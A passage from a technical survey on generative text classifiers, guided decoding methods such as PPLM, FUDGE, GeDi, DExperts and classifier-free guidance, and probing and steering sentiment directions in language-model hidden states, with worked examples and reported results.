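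With the full data and twelve layers, the best model was trained to fill in missing words, including the label. This shows that learning to predict words can help a classifier even if the final step is discriminative. It isn't evidence for running a model in reverse, because this model never compares the likelihood of a text under different labels.

Kasa and colleagues also measured calibration, most closely on movie-review sentences with five grades of sentiment. The encoder was well calibrated at every amount of data. When data was scarce, the twelve-layer generative classifier was better calibrated than a similar model with the label at the end on seven of the nine datasets. Larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones, and sometimes worse. The movie-review sentences average 25 tokens, so they are a weak test of how errors accumulate over a long text.

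### Noise and shortcuts

Researchers disagree about whether generative classifiers are more robust, partly because they test different things. Kasa and colleagues deleted or replaced words at random and measured how many they had to change to reduce each model's score by 10%. At twelve layers, they had to delete 51.1% of the words for the encoder and 37.8% for the generative classifier, or replace 32.2% and 28.9%. The encoder also did better at six layers, though for deletions the difference was only about one percentage point.

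Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, studied shortcuts using unaltered text. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a classifier relies on, such as one between mentions of roasted malt and five-star reviews. Shortcuts fail on texts that break the pattern, so Li and colleagues measured each classifier's accuracy on the group of texts where it did worst, as well as its overall accuracy.

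Their one text dataset, CivilComments, consists of online comments that a classifier has to label as toxic or not. A standard discriminative classifier was right on 90.6% of test comments overall but only 53.3% of those in its worst group. The generative classifier did better on the worst group, at 61.4%, but worse overall, at 79.8%. A discriminative classifier trained with rebalanced data came close to the generative one on the worst group, at 58.1%, and kept an overall accuracy of 90.1%.

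Li and colleagues also trained the same transformer both ways, so that only the training objective differed. The discriminative version scored 91.4% overall and 35.7% on the worst group. Training it to predict the words of the comment as well barely changed the scores, which were 91.7% and 35.4%. The benefit therefore seems to come from predicting the text given the label, not just from learning about text in general. But the worst-group scores of the two discriminative classifiers, 53.3% and 35.7%, are further apart than those of the better one and the generative classifier, so the size of the benefit depends on which discriminative classifier is used for comparison.

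The proposed explanation is that a discriminative classifier has little left to learn once it finds a shortcut. If it gets most training examples right by looking for mentions of roasted malt, its loss is low and further training changes it little. A generative classifier still has to predict all the other words, so it keeps learning how they depend on the label. Measurements of how strongly each example changed the model during training fit this account. On CivilComments, the effect of typical examples faded quickly in the discriminative model but not in the generative one.

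The generative model still uses the shortcut, counting roasted malt as evidence for five stars, but it also takes more of the other evidence into account. In simulations with simple numerical data, Li and colleagues found that the generative method relied on whichever features were most consistently associated with the label. When they made the genuine feature less consistent, it did worse than the discriminative method on both typical and atypical cases.

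The two sets of findings are compatible, as Kasa and colleagues point out. Random replacements produce text that nobody would write, and a generative classifier has to assign a probability to every odd word. A comment on which a shortcut fails is normal writing paired with a label it doesn't usually have, so a classifier can handle one kind of text well and the other badly.

The evidence on shortcuts is not settled either. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) cites another 2026 study, which found that generative classifiers are not inherently immune to shortcuts. Its own experiments instead test whether a trained classifier gives the same text the same label when only the computing setup changes. Switching to less precise arithmetic changed about 1% of the generative classifier's labels, in cases where the two leading labels were nearly tied, and none of the encoder's.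 Padding, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long, caused a larger problem. In models based on GPT-2, the filler went in front of the text and shifted the position number of every word, which changed the label in about one in five comparisons. Numbering only the real words fixed this.

### Writing well and classifying well are different skills

A model that writes convincing reviews for each label may seem bound to classify them well, and vice versa. But classification depends only on how the probabilities for different labels compare. Li and colleagues show with a short argument how far the two abilities can come apart. Take a good conditional model p(x|a) and mix it with any text distribution q(x) that ignores the label:

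p′(x|a) = λ × p(x|a) + (1 − λ) × q(x)

With λ at 0.01 and q a model of weather reports, the mixture generates a weather report 99 times out of 100, whatever label the user requests. For any beer review x, q(x) adds the same amount to the review's probability under every label, so the order of the labels stays the same. With equal priors, the mixture therefore classifies exactly as well as the original model, despite being nearly useless for generating reviews. Classification accuracy is thus evidence that a model has learned how labels differ, but not that it can generate suitable text.

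Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that has learned to write with labels can also recognize them when none is given. Their paper, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, is the study of artificial grammars that Fan and colleagues cited.

Each sequence in the experiment comes from a grammar that expands a single starting symbol in five steps. Each step has two possible sets of rules, which makes 32 grammars, and a label for each step indicates which set applies. Higuchi and colleagues trained some models without labels and others with labels for one, three or all five steps. Only half of the labelled models' training sequences included the labels.

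Higuchi and colleagues then gave the models the beginning of a sequence without labels and used probes, small classifiers trained on the hidden states, to see whether the grammar could be read from them. After five symbols, models trained with labels for three or five steps were at about chance level, and the model trained without labels was clearly better. By 50 or 100 symbols, most of the difference had gone. The share of continuations that were grammatical followed a similar pattern:

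| Labels in training | After 5 symbols | After 10 | After 25 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One step | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three steps | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five steps | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the kind of weighted average described earlier, which requires a model to estimate both how probable each label is and what would come next under each. Training with labels makes it easier to learn what comes next under each label, but gives the model less practice at estimating which label applies. This matters less with a long prompt, which makes the label obvious. However, all the models predicted the next symbol about equally well at every position, including early ones, and it isn't clear how such similar predictions lead to such different continuations.

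Higuchi and colleagues probed for the grammar in the hidden states of a model that had received no label, so the experiment does not show that running a model in reverse fails on short texts. Running a model in reverse means supplying each label in turn and comparing the likelihoods. They did not try this with all 32 combinations, but it might have revealed the grammar even where the probes did not detect it, because the labelled models predicted sequences much better with labels than without.

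### Describing the labels in words

The generative classifiers described so far learned their labels from labelled examples. *GEN-Z* (Kumar, Park and Tsvetkov, 2023) needs no such examples because it describes each label in a sentence. An ordinary pretrained model then estimates how probable the text is after a description such as "This Reddit post contains hate speech about race". For beer reviews, the descriptions might be "This BeerAdvocate review praises the beer" and "This BeerAdvocate review criticizes the beer".

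The more familiar method is to put the text first and pick the label that the model rates as the more probable continuation. One difficulty is that the model may split its probability among words with similar meanings, such as "good", "great" and "excellent", leaving little for "positive" even after an enthusiastic review. Scoring the review under each label avoids this, because the program compares probabilities for the same words.

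The wording of the description still affects the result. Kumar and colleagues wrote one description per label, had ChatGPT produce 20 paraphrases, and checked them by hand. In each test they used up to ten paraphrases per label and added up the probabilities of the text given each one. The benefit leveled off at six to ten paraphrases.

With GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, this method scored highest on 14 of 17 tasks among the methods that used no examples. Each score is F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the labels. In classifying movie-review sentences as positive or negative, the method scored 80.0 with a single description that didn't mention the source of the text, 87.1 with one that did, and 91.7 with several paraphrases. The best method that predicted the label directly scored 75.7.

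Kumar and colleagues describe their results as on par with those of strong methods that put 8 or 16 examples in the prompt. Compared with the best such method on each of 12 tasks, their method scored higher on four, all involving hate speech, the same on one and lower on seven. It trailed by the most when sorting encyclopedia articles into 14 categories, scoring 80.1 against 92.4 for the best method with examples. Most errors on that task involved albums, films and written works, whose short descriptions were too similar.

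The models in these tests date from 2019 to 2023, and none was instruction-tuned. Kumar and colleagues excluded instruction-tuned models because they are trained mainly to predict an answer from an input, which would have made the comparison unfair. The results therefore don't show that scoring the text beats asking a current model for the label.

### One pass per label

A discriminative classifier gives the probabilities of all the labels after processing a text once, but a generative classifier has to process the text again for each label. This is manageable with five possible star ratings, but Lipton and colleagues had to run a beer review through the network about 1,000 times to identify its author. Inferring two attributes together requires a pass for each combination, so five ratings and five categories require 25 passes. Using several descriptions of each label also multiplies the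 passes, so 14 labels with ten descriptions each require 140.

Kasa and colleagues note that a computer can run these passes in parallel, which saves time but not computation. Training can also be slower. In Yogatama and colleagues' experiments, the generative classifiers took about two hours to train on the smallest dataset and two days on the largest, compared with 20 minutes and six hours for the discriminative ones. The generative classifiers computed a probability for every word in a large vocabulary at each position, whereas the discriminative ones only chose among at most 14 labels.

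## Using a classifier to guide each next word

Guided decoding lets a classifier steer a language model that has never seen a label.

### The rule for one word

Suppose the text so far is "This stout is" and the user wants a positive review. Bayes' rule, applied to the next token alone, gives

p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, a) = p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) × p(a | x₁, …, xₜ) / p(a | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the program can leave it out and rescale the results to add up to one. Most methods also raise the classifier's probability to a weight ω:

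p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, a) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) × p(a | x₁, …, xₜ)^ω

A weight of 0 switches the guidance off, a weight of 1 is Bayes' rule, and higher weights strengthen the control.

The classifier's term is a forecast about the complete review. "This stout is fine" might continue with "and I'd happily order it again" or with "but not at this price", so a positive review is only somewhat likely. Here is an invented example with three candidates:

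| Next word | Base probability | Probability of a positive review | Weight 1 | Weight 3 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| fine | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| awful | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.0001 | 0.00 |

For weight 1, the products are 0.19, 0.30 and 0.015. Dividing each by their sum, 0.505, gives the probabilities in the table. "Fine" is still the most probable word, as it should be, because many positive reviews use mild words.

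Each extra unit of weight multiplies the odds of "great" against "fine" by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. The two words are equally likely at a weight of about 2, and at 10 "great" is nearly certain. This happens because the classifier's preference for "great" counts ω times, while the language model's preference for "fine" counts only once. Strong guidance therefore favors the words that most clearly indicate the label at every step, which makes the generated text more positive and less varied than real positive reviews.

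With a weight w other than 1, picking words one at a time is also not the same as picking whole reviews in proportion to p(x) × p(a|x)^w. At weight 1, the sum of 0.505 is the probability of a positive review before the next word is known. Multiplying all the steps together therefore cancels each step's sum with the classifier's probability from the step before, which leaves p(x) × p(a|x) / p(a), or exactly p(x|a). At weight 3, the sum would have to be 0.505³, or about 0.13, to cancel in the same way, but it is 0.28.

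Two practical problems remain even at weight 1. The program needs the classifier's score for every candidate token, and a vocabulary has tens of thousands of them. Classifiers also usually learn from complete texts, so their scores for a three-word opening may be worthless.

### Gradients from a small classifier

PPLM, a method from Dathathri and colleagues, changes the model's hidden states so that all the next-token probabilities shift at once. This avoids the computation needed to score each candidate individually.

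For every earlier token, a transformer stores vectors called keys and values, which it computes from the hidden states and uses when it processes later tokens. Call this stored history H. PPLM looks for a change ΔH that makes the requested label more probable. It computes the gradient g of log p(a | H + ΔH), which is the direction in which a small change raises that quantity fastest, and takes a step of size α:

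ΔH ← ΔH + α × g / ‖g‖^γ

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, and γ controls how much the step is adjusted for that length. The program takes 3 to 10 such steps, runs the model again with the changed history, and samples a word. Then it starts over for the next word.

The probability p(a | H + ΔH) can come from either a word list or a one-layer classifier. With a word list, it is the total probability that the model gives to the listed words as the next token. A list for the topic of space, for example, would include words like "Earth". The classifier reads the average of the hidden states and has about 1,000 parameters per attribute, compared with 345 million in the version of GPT-2 that Dathathri and colleagues steered.

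PPLM has two safeguards against improbable text that the classifier wrongly scores as having the desired attribute. It adds a penalty for moving the next-token probabilities away from those of the unchanged model. It also samples from a blend of the two distributions, p̃^γ′ × p^(1−γ′), where p̃ comes from the changed model, p comes from the unchanged one, and γ′ is usually between 0.8 and 0.95.

In the original evaluation, human judges rated 11.1% of unguided texts as on topic, compared with 46.9% of texts generated with changed hidden states. Generating several of these texts and keeping the one the attribute model scored highest raised the share to 51.7%. The same selection among unguided texts reached only 15.8%, because few of the candidates were on topic.

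For sentiment, by contrast, selection alone raised accuracy from 19.3% to 41.5%, about as much as changing the hidden states did (39.6%). Using both raised it to 73.7%. Changing the hidden states without selection also lowered the fluency rating from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5.

The samples show guidance pushing the model toward obvious words. Asked to continue "The chicken" positively, the model wrote that it was "wonderfully moist, perfectly delicious, superbly fresh". Asked for negative sentiment, it wrote "The chickenpox epidemic", which is negative but no longer about chicken.

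PPLM needs very little training, or none if it uses a word list. But it needs full access to the model's hidden states and gradients, so it can't be used with models available only through a company's interface. It is also slow, because each word takes several forward and backward passes through the network.

### Judging unfinished text

Dathathri and colleagues also tried directly raising the probabilities of the words on a list, which takes less computation. Judges found 35.7% of the resulting texts on topic, against 47.8% for PPLM in the same comparison. They concluded that shifting the hidden states works better than reweighting the output, partly because reweighting a list doesn't raise the probabilities of related words that aren't on it.

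*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) reweighted the language model's next-word probabilities using a classifier and outperformed PPLM. The classifier predicts whether the finished text will have the desired attribute, instead of looking only at the next word.

The training examples are reviews cut off after the first token, the second, the third and so on. A positive review of 200 tokens gives 200 examples, all labelled "positive", and a negative review gives examples labelled "negative". Since "This stout is" opens reviews of both kinds, the classifier does best by learning what share of reviews with that opening are positive. This share is the p(a | x₁, …, xₜ) used in the rule.

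A forecast of this kind can favor words with no obvious connection to the label. In a text about space, the model wrote about "a mysterious ship" that would land on Earth. "Ship" was not on the word list, but it made "Earth" a likely continuation. In another test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "fear". It wrote "pretty" first, which left room for "clear" as the tenth and last syllable.

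FUDGE needs only the language model's output probabilities and a classifier that splits text into the same tokens. To save time, Yang and Klein used a small recurrent network as the classifier and scored only the 200 most probable candidates at each step. Human judges rated 74% of FUDGE's texts as on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's, and found the two about equally fluent. Simply raising the probability of words from a topic list put 49% of texts on topic, but their fluency was rated 2.50 out of 5 because the model kept repeating those words.

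For the couplets, an automatic check of meter, rhyme and sentence ending passed 44% of FUDGE's attempts and none of PPLM's. The check passed only 45% of Shakespeare's lines, so it measures how well the methods meet a narrow rule more than how good their poetry is.

Yang and Klein kept the weight at 1 because any other value departs from Bayes' rule. With that weight, the control can be mild. When they guided a Spanish-to-English translation system toward formal language, a separate classifier's average probability that the output was formal rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the translations stayed as accurate as before. Using a separate model to rewrite the translations, instead of guiding the system, raised formality to 0.97 but cut the translation score by more than half.

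The method depends on the accuracy of its forecasts. Strictly, each forecast should average over the ways the language model being guided might continue the text. For topics and couplets, Yang and Klein came close to this by training on 10 million texts sampled from GPT-2 itself. They trained their formality classifier on labelled sentences about entertainment and music, which could continue quite differently from the translated phone conversations it was applied to.

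*TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) replaces the learned forecast with a calculation. It approximates the language model with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of text model, which makes it possible to add up the label's probability over all possible continuations without generating them. This works only if the classifier is also simple, and errors in the approximation carry over into the forecast.

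### Scoring every candidate at once

A generative classifier makes the limit of 200 candidates unnecessary. An ordinary classifier has to process "This stout is great", "This stout is fine" and every other possibility separately. A generative classifier uses a conditional language model, which processes "This stout is" once for a given label and returns a probability for every possible next token.

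Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, used this to guide a large language model with a smaller conditional one. The small model runs once with the requested label and once with its opposite. Bayes' rule then turns the two sets of probabilities into the classifier's verdict on every candidate:

p(a | x₁, …, xₜ) = p(a) × p(x₁, …, xₜ | a)^(c/t) / Σ p(a′) × p(x₁, …, xₜ | a′)^(c/t)

The sum in the denominator covers both labels, t is the number of tokens so far, and c is a constant learned in training. Dividing by t counters the overconfidence of generative classifiers on long texts.

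Suppose both labels fit the text so far equally well, and ignore the exponent. If "great" has a probability of 0.10 under the positive label and 0.02 under the negative one, the probability that the text is positive after "great" is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.02), or 0.83. If the small model was trained on movie reviews, "cinematic" might have a probability of 0.05 under both labels. The probability of a positive text is then 0.5, so the guidance neither favors nor penalizes the word. Comparing the two labels therefore cancels out the small model's bias toward movie vocabulary while keeping the differences related to sentiment.

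Experiments support this. Krause and colleagues trained the small model on movie reviews and asked for continuations of book openings. Human raters said that 61% of the continuations resembled movie reviews when the small model wrote them itself under the positive label, compared with 2% when it guided a larger version of GPT-2. On a scale from 1 to 5, the guided texts averaged 3.65 for positivity when the request was positive and 1.98 when it was negative, compared with 3.18 for unguided text. PPLM averaged 3.53 and 2.62 and took over 30 times as long per word.

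Steering by topic would ordinarily require the guide to make one pass per topic. To avoid this, Krause and colleagues trained the guide on texts preceded by a topic name and a code for whether that topic was correct. The guide then needs only two passes for any topic, one with the code "true" and one with "false". It was trained on only four news topics, but new ones such as "space" or "climate" also worked, at least when the opening was short and neutral. They worked less well with longer openings.

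GeDi requires labelled text and a fine-tuned language model, here one with 345 million parameters. Generative classifiers tend to be less accurate than other classifiers, so its training also rewards correct classification, which makes the guide somewhat worse at predicting text. GeDi needs only next-token probabilities from the large model, which must use the same vocabulary. It steers strongly, using a weight above 1 and removing candidates with a low probability of the requested label. This makes the output less varied and, judging by later tests, less fluent.

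### Contrasting two models

One can also skip the classifier and compare the two models' predictions directly. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on text with the desired attribute (the expert) and another on text with the opposite attribute (the anti-expert). The scores before softmax, called logits, are then combined as

z + α × (z⁺ − z⁻)

where z comes from the language model that writes the text, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert. In terms of probabilities, this is

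p(xₜ | …) × (p⁺(xₜ | …) / p⁻(xₜ | …))^α

rescaled to add up to one. A word gains if the expert finds it more probable than the anti-expert does.

This method resembles GeDi but steers the output considerably more strongly. If the expert and anti-expert were perfect models of positive and negative reviews, the ratio of the probabilities they give each word would be proportional to the odds of a positive review after that word. In the earlier example, those odds are 19 for "great" (0.95/0.05), 1.5 for "fine" and about 0.05 for "awful". With α at 1, "great" gets a probability of 0.83, compared with 0.38 under Bayes' rule.

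The difference is greatest once a text is already clearly positive. If a classifier gives 0.95 after one word and 0.99 after another, the probabilities barely differ, but the odds are 19 and 99. DExperts therefore still strongly favors the more positive word when a classifier's probabilities would have little effect. For sentiment, Liu and colleagues set α to 3.2, which would give "great" a probability of 99.9% with perfect experts, though the probabilities from real experts presumably differ less.

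To keep the experts from ruining the text, the program first discards the words to which the main language model assigns low probability. The experts then rerank only the remaining words, so they can't bring back an implausible one.

When guided toward positive sentiment, DExperts continued neutral openings with positive text 94% of the time, compared with 86% for GeDi and 50% without guidance. The classifier that judged sentiment was trained on the same collection of movie reviews as the experts, which may have raised DExperts' score, but human raters also preferred DExperts. GeDi came close on negative sentiment, though its text was less fluent and less relevant.

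The main extra work is preparing two models, though they can be small. The smallest version of GPT-2 worked about as well as one several times larger. For reducing toxicity, about 650 toxic comments and a few minutes of training were enough to match GeDi. Liu and colleagues also steered a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, which showed only the 100 most probable tokens at each step. This reduced the share of openings that led to at least one toxic text in 25 attempts from 52% to 11%.

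Both models matter, because steering away from negative text evidently doesn't always make the text positive. With only a negative anti-expert, 61% of texts from neutral openings were positive, compared with 4% of texts from openings that normally lead to negative text.

The experts also see only the text being written, not any source text it is meant to follow. In one rewriting test, a complaint about "horrible staff" at a restaurant with great food became "A very nice restaurant", which has the right sentiment but no longer mentions the staff.

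### Contrasting a model with itself

Classifier-free guidance needs no second model. It came from image generation, and Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied it to ordinary language models. By Bayes' rule, p(a|x) is proportional to p(x|a)/p(x), so a model that can write both with and without a label already contains a classifier. Substituting this ratio into the guided rule gives, for each word,

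log p(xₜ | …) + γ × (log p(xₜ | …, a) − log p(xₜ | …))

again followed by rescaling. The program runs the same model twice, with the label in the prompt and without it, and exaggerates the difference. A γ of 0 ignores the label and a γ of 1 is ordinary prompting. If the model's probabilities were exact, a γ of 3 would reproduce the weight-3 column in the table.

The second run can also use a negative prompt, a description of what to move away from. Sanchez and colleagues tested this on a chatbot by contrasting its default instructions with altered ones, such as a request to write a sad response. At a γ of 5, an enthusiastic explanation of the Cambridge Analytica data scandal begins "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" At a γ of 3, human voters judged that the guided response followed the altered instructions better than the unguided one in 75% of comparisons, and it still addressed the user's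 question about equally well. Responses became less relevant at a γ of 4 or higher.

Programming tests measure the loss of variety more exactly. With a γ of 1.1, a small code-writing model solved 11.8% of problems on the first try, up from 11.0%. But the share it solved at least once in 100 tries fell from 22.0% to 20.1%, because it no longer solved some problems that it had occasionally solved by luck. A γ of 2 reduced the first-try rate to 8.6% and the 100-try rate to 17.6%.

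The method requires no training, just access to the model's output probabilities. But it can only amplify a difference that the label already makes. If the model hasn't learned what a label means, the two runs give the same probabilities and guidance has no effect. If it has learned the wrong meaning, guidance makes the error worse. This may be why guidance worked better in the experiment by Fan and colleagues when the topic labels had appeared in the model's training data.

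Fan and colleagues also warn that the guided probabilities no longer reflect the model's real uncertainty, so one can't use them in tests that compare the likelihoods of different answers. *Progress by Pieces* (2025), which applies the technique to models that generate images piece by piece, notes that later analyses found it generally incorrect to interpret the method as sampling whole texts from a reweighted distribution. For text, this is because the cancellation described above fails.

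### What recent work has kept

The rule has outlasted the small attribute classifiers. In much of the work from 2025 and 2026, a reward model takes the classifier's place, usually one trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general form as

p(xₜ | …) × exp(w × r(x₁, …, xₜ))

where r is the reward for the text so far and w is a weight. If the reward is the logarithm of a classifier's probability, the second factor becomes p(a | x₁, …, xₜ)^w, and this is the rule from the start of the section. The main alternative is to generate several complete responses and keep the one with the highest reward. This avoids judging unfinished text, but as the PPLM results for topics show, it helps little if good candidates are rare.

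Recent methods also still score every possible next token in one pass. *UniARM* (2026) builds on autoregressive reward models, which are language models whose next-token log probabilities serve as rewards. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) multiplies the main model's probability for each token by the reward model's probability, raised to a power that sets its influence. The paper's reason is that fine-tuning a model with 1 or 7 billion parameters is often feasible when fine-tuning one with 70 billion is not. *LLMdoctor* (2026) likewise uses a small "doctor" model to guide a large "patient" model. Krause and colleagues made much the same argument for GeDi, when the large model had 1.5 billion parameters.

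Contrasting two sets of predictions is useful for more than controlling sentiment. In *Beyond Tokens*, the survey by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) lists DExperts alongside other methods that make such comparisons. Some compare a model's predictions with and without a source document, to make it rely more on the document. Others compare different layers of one network to reduce factual errors. Guided decoding is now also used to resist attempts to get around a model's safety training, check steps of reasoning and keep computer code valid.

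Work on attribute control itself continues on a smaller scale. *C3TG* (2025) adjusts a large model's token probabilities with classifiers chosen from a set of 17. *ECO Decoding* (2025) varies the control weight from word to word according to entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the options. This makes sense given the table above, because a weight that helps where several words would fit can do harm where only one does.

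*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) revives the word list, which requires no classifier training. The method scores each token by how much more often it occurs in texts with a given label than in other texts, with a correction for rare tokens. At each step, it takes the model's most probable candidates and adds a fixed bonus to the logits of those most typical of the label. Restricting the bonus to probable candidates may prevent the repetition that Yang and Klein saw with a simpler list.

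An and colleagues tested this method on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They requested text at one of three reading levels, and the language model GPT-4o classified 85% of the texts as being at the requested level. GeDi, DExperts and plain prompting all scored between 35% and 39%, close to chance. On politeness, the method scored 77% against 69% for DExperts, but its text had a higher perplexity (25.9 against 15.6).

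Scores so close to chance suggest that GeDi and DExperts were poorly suited to the reading-level task. The weak result for prompting is unsurprising, because An and colleagues used versions of Llama without instruction tuning. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether guidance adds anything to a model that follows instructions well.

Researchers have also applied the rule to diffusion language models, which start from noise or blanks and refine many tokens together. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) describes a version that, in each round, multiplies the model's probability by the classifier's probability raised to a weight. *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026) uses diffusion to plan a continuation before writing it, with a small classifier guiding the plan. It achieved a better balance of control and fluency than DExperts for negative sentiment and for reducing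 toxicity. Like PPLM, it needs only a small classifier for a new attribute, but the language model has to be built for this method.

*Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) states that classifier-free guidance is not widely adopted for generating text with large language models, and applies the idea in reinforcement learning, where it shapes the model during training. One obstacle to guiding words directly is that some interfaces return only finished text, without the word probabilities that guidance would reweight. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) does not use these probabilities. It adjusts the vectors that represent the input, observes how the output changes, and leaves the choice of each word to the model.

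## How models represent sentiment in their hidden states

PPLM's small classifier can predict sentiment from GPT-2's hidden states, although GPT-2 was never trained on sentiment labels. The hidden states must therefore contain some information about sentiment. This doesn't show that GPT-2 uses that information when it generates text, which matters for methods that try to control sentiment by changing hidden states.

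### Reading an attribute with a probe

PPLM's classifier is a probe, like those that Higuchi and colleagues trained to look for grammars in hidden states. To probe for sentiment, a researcher runs labelled reviews through the model and saves a hidden state h from one layer, usually the last token's or an average over the text. The researcher then trains the probe to predict each review's label from h. With two labels, a common choice is logistic regression:

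p(positive | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The probe measures how far h lies along the direction of w.

Researchers tend to keep probes this simple. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, quotes the concern that a more complex probe might infer features that the network doesn't use. But even a simple probe can detect unused features, because hidden states can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never access, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, notes. A probe can also rely on a shortcut. For example, if most five-star beer reviews are about stouts, a probe trained to detect five-star ratings may detect stouts instead.

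Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, found information that a probe could read but the model didn't seem to need. They studied BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. Their probes identified where phrases start and end with 85% and 83% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. They then deleted this information by training a probe, removing its direction from the hidden states, and repeating until no new probe did better than guessing. BERT's accuracy at predicting words rose slightly from 94.0%. Deleting information about basic parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut the accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%.

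In that experiment, BERT's input included the words it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, as in BERT's training, deleting information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, slightly more than deleting random directions did. A model may therefore use an attribute for one task and not for another.

### Removing a direction or setting its value

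To test whether a model uses a direction, one can change the hidden states along it and see what happens to the output. Let v be the direction, scaled to length 1, so that h·v is the hidden state's value along v. Removing the direction means subtracting that part:

h′ = h − (h·v) v

The other test sets the value to a chosen number c:

h′ = h − (h·v) v + c v

Hidden states have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If h is (3, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the value of h along v is 2.6. Subtracting 2.6v from h gives (1.44, −1.08), whose value along v is zero. Setting the value to −2.6 instead gives (−0.12, −3.16). If v represents sentiment, this second change turns a positive state into an equally negative one and leaves the part of h at right angles to v unchanged.

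A safe way to choose c is to copy the value from another text. For example, the value from "This movie was terrible" can replace the one in "This movie was great". Researchers call this activation patching, and it keeps the value within a range the model normally produces. The more common way to control output is to add a steering vector without first removing the existing value.

If removing the component along v harms performance, the model was relying on something along v. If removing it does no harm, the model may not need the attribute, or it may have the same information elsewhere. If setting that component's value changes the output, v can influence what the model writes, but the model may not normally use v that way. Both tests need a comparison with other directions, since changing hidden states can harm performance regardless of what the direction represents.

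### One unit in a network trained on product reviews

The best-known early example comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, of 82 million Amazon product reviews. Unlike the beer-review network, it was trained without ratings. It had a single layer of 4,096 units, each contributing one number to the hidden state, and took about a month to train.

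Radford and colleagues then trained a logistic regression classifier on the network's final state for each text. It classified sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative with 91.8% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for the best earlier system, which combined 30 models. Training on a few hundred labelled sentences was enough to beat all earlier results.

Their probe included a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. One of the units that still mattered usually had a clearly high value after the network had processed a positive movie review from IMDB, and a clearly low value after a negative one. A simple cut-off on this unit's value classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly. A probe that used all 4,096 units classified 92.88% correctly, only about half a percentage point more.

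Radford and colleagues suggest that the network learned to track sentiment because sentiment helps predict the rest of a review. This fits the weighted average described earlier, in which a model that isn't given the label has to estimate it from the text so far.

To test whether the unit affected the network's writing, Radford and colleagues fixed its value at 1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. With the value at 1, one sample began "Best hammock ever!" With the value at −1, another called a package "A waste of time and money". The control was imperfect, and some of the negative reviews included praise such as "Great little item." The researchers suspect this reflects the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

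This is good evidence that the unit influences sentiment, but the paper gives only ten random samples. It doesn't report how effectively the unit controls sentiment, or what happens after fixing a different unit or removing this one. The evidence for the unit's accuracy on IMDB is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its effect on generated text.

The network's representation of sentiment was also tied to product reviews. On 598,000 Yelp reviews of businesses, a probe on all the units reached 95.22% accuracy, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used common words and phrases. The probe's accuracy barely improved after about ten labelled examples. Radford and colleagues point out that Yelp reviews discuss topics such as hospitality and atmosphere, which product reviews don't cover.

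### One direction in transformers

A transformer can represent sentiment as a direction across many hidden units rather than in a single unit. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for such a direction in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of openly available models. They used positive and negative versions of sentences such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it".

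They found the direction in five ways:

- subtracting the average hidden state for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones
- dividing the hidden states into two clusters without using labels and taking the difference between the cluster centers
- finding the direction along which the hidden states vary most
- training a logistic-regression probe
- training a direction so that swapping its value between a positive and a negative sentence changes the model's next word as much as possible

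The directions were similar, with cosine similarities from 0.73 to 0.99 in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 (1 means the same direction and 0 means directions at right angles). A random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 with any of them. Clustering found the direction from just 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives.

Despite this similarity, the directions differed greatly in how well they controlled the model:

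| How the direction was found | Words classified correctly | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 80% | 17.4% |
| Two clusters | 78% | 14.8% |
| Greatest variation | 81% | 12.3% |
| Probe | 89% | 16.8% |
| Trained for its effect | 86% | 53.5% |

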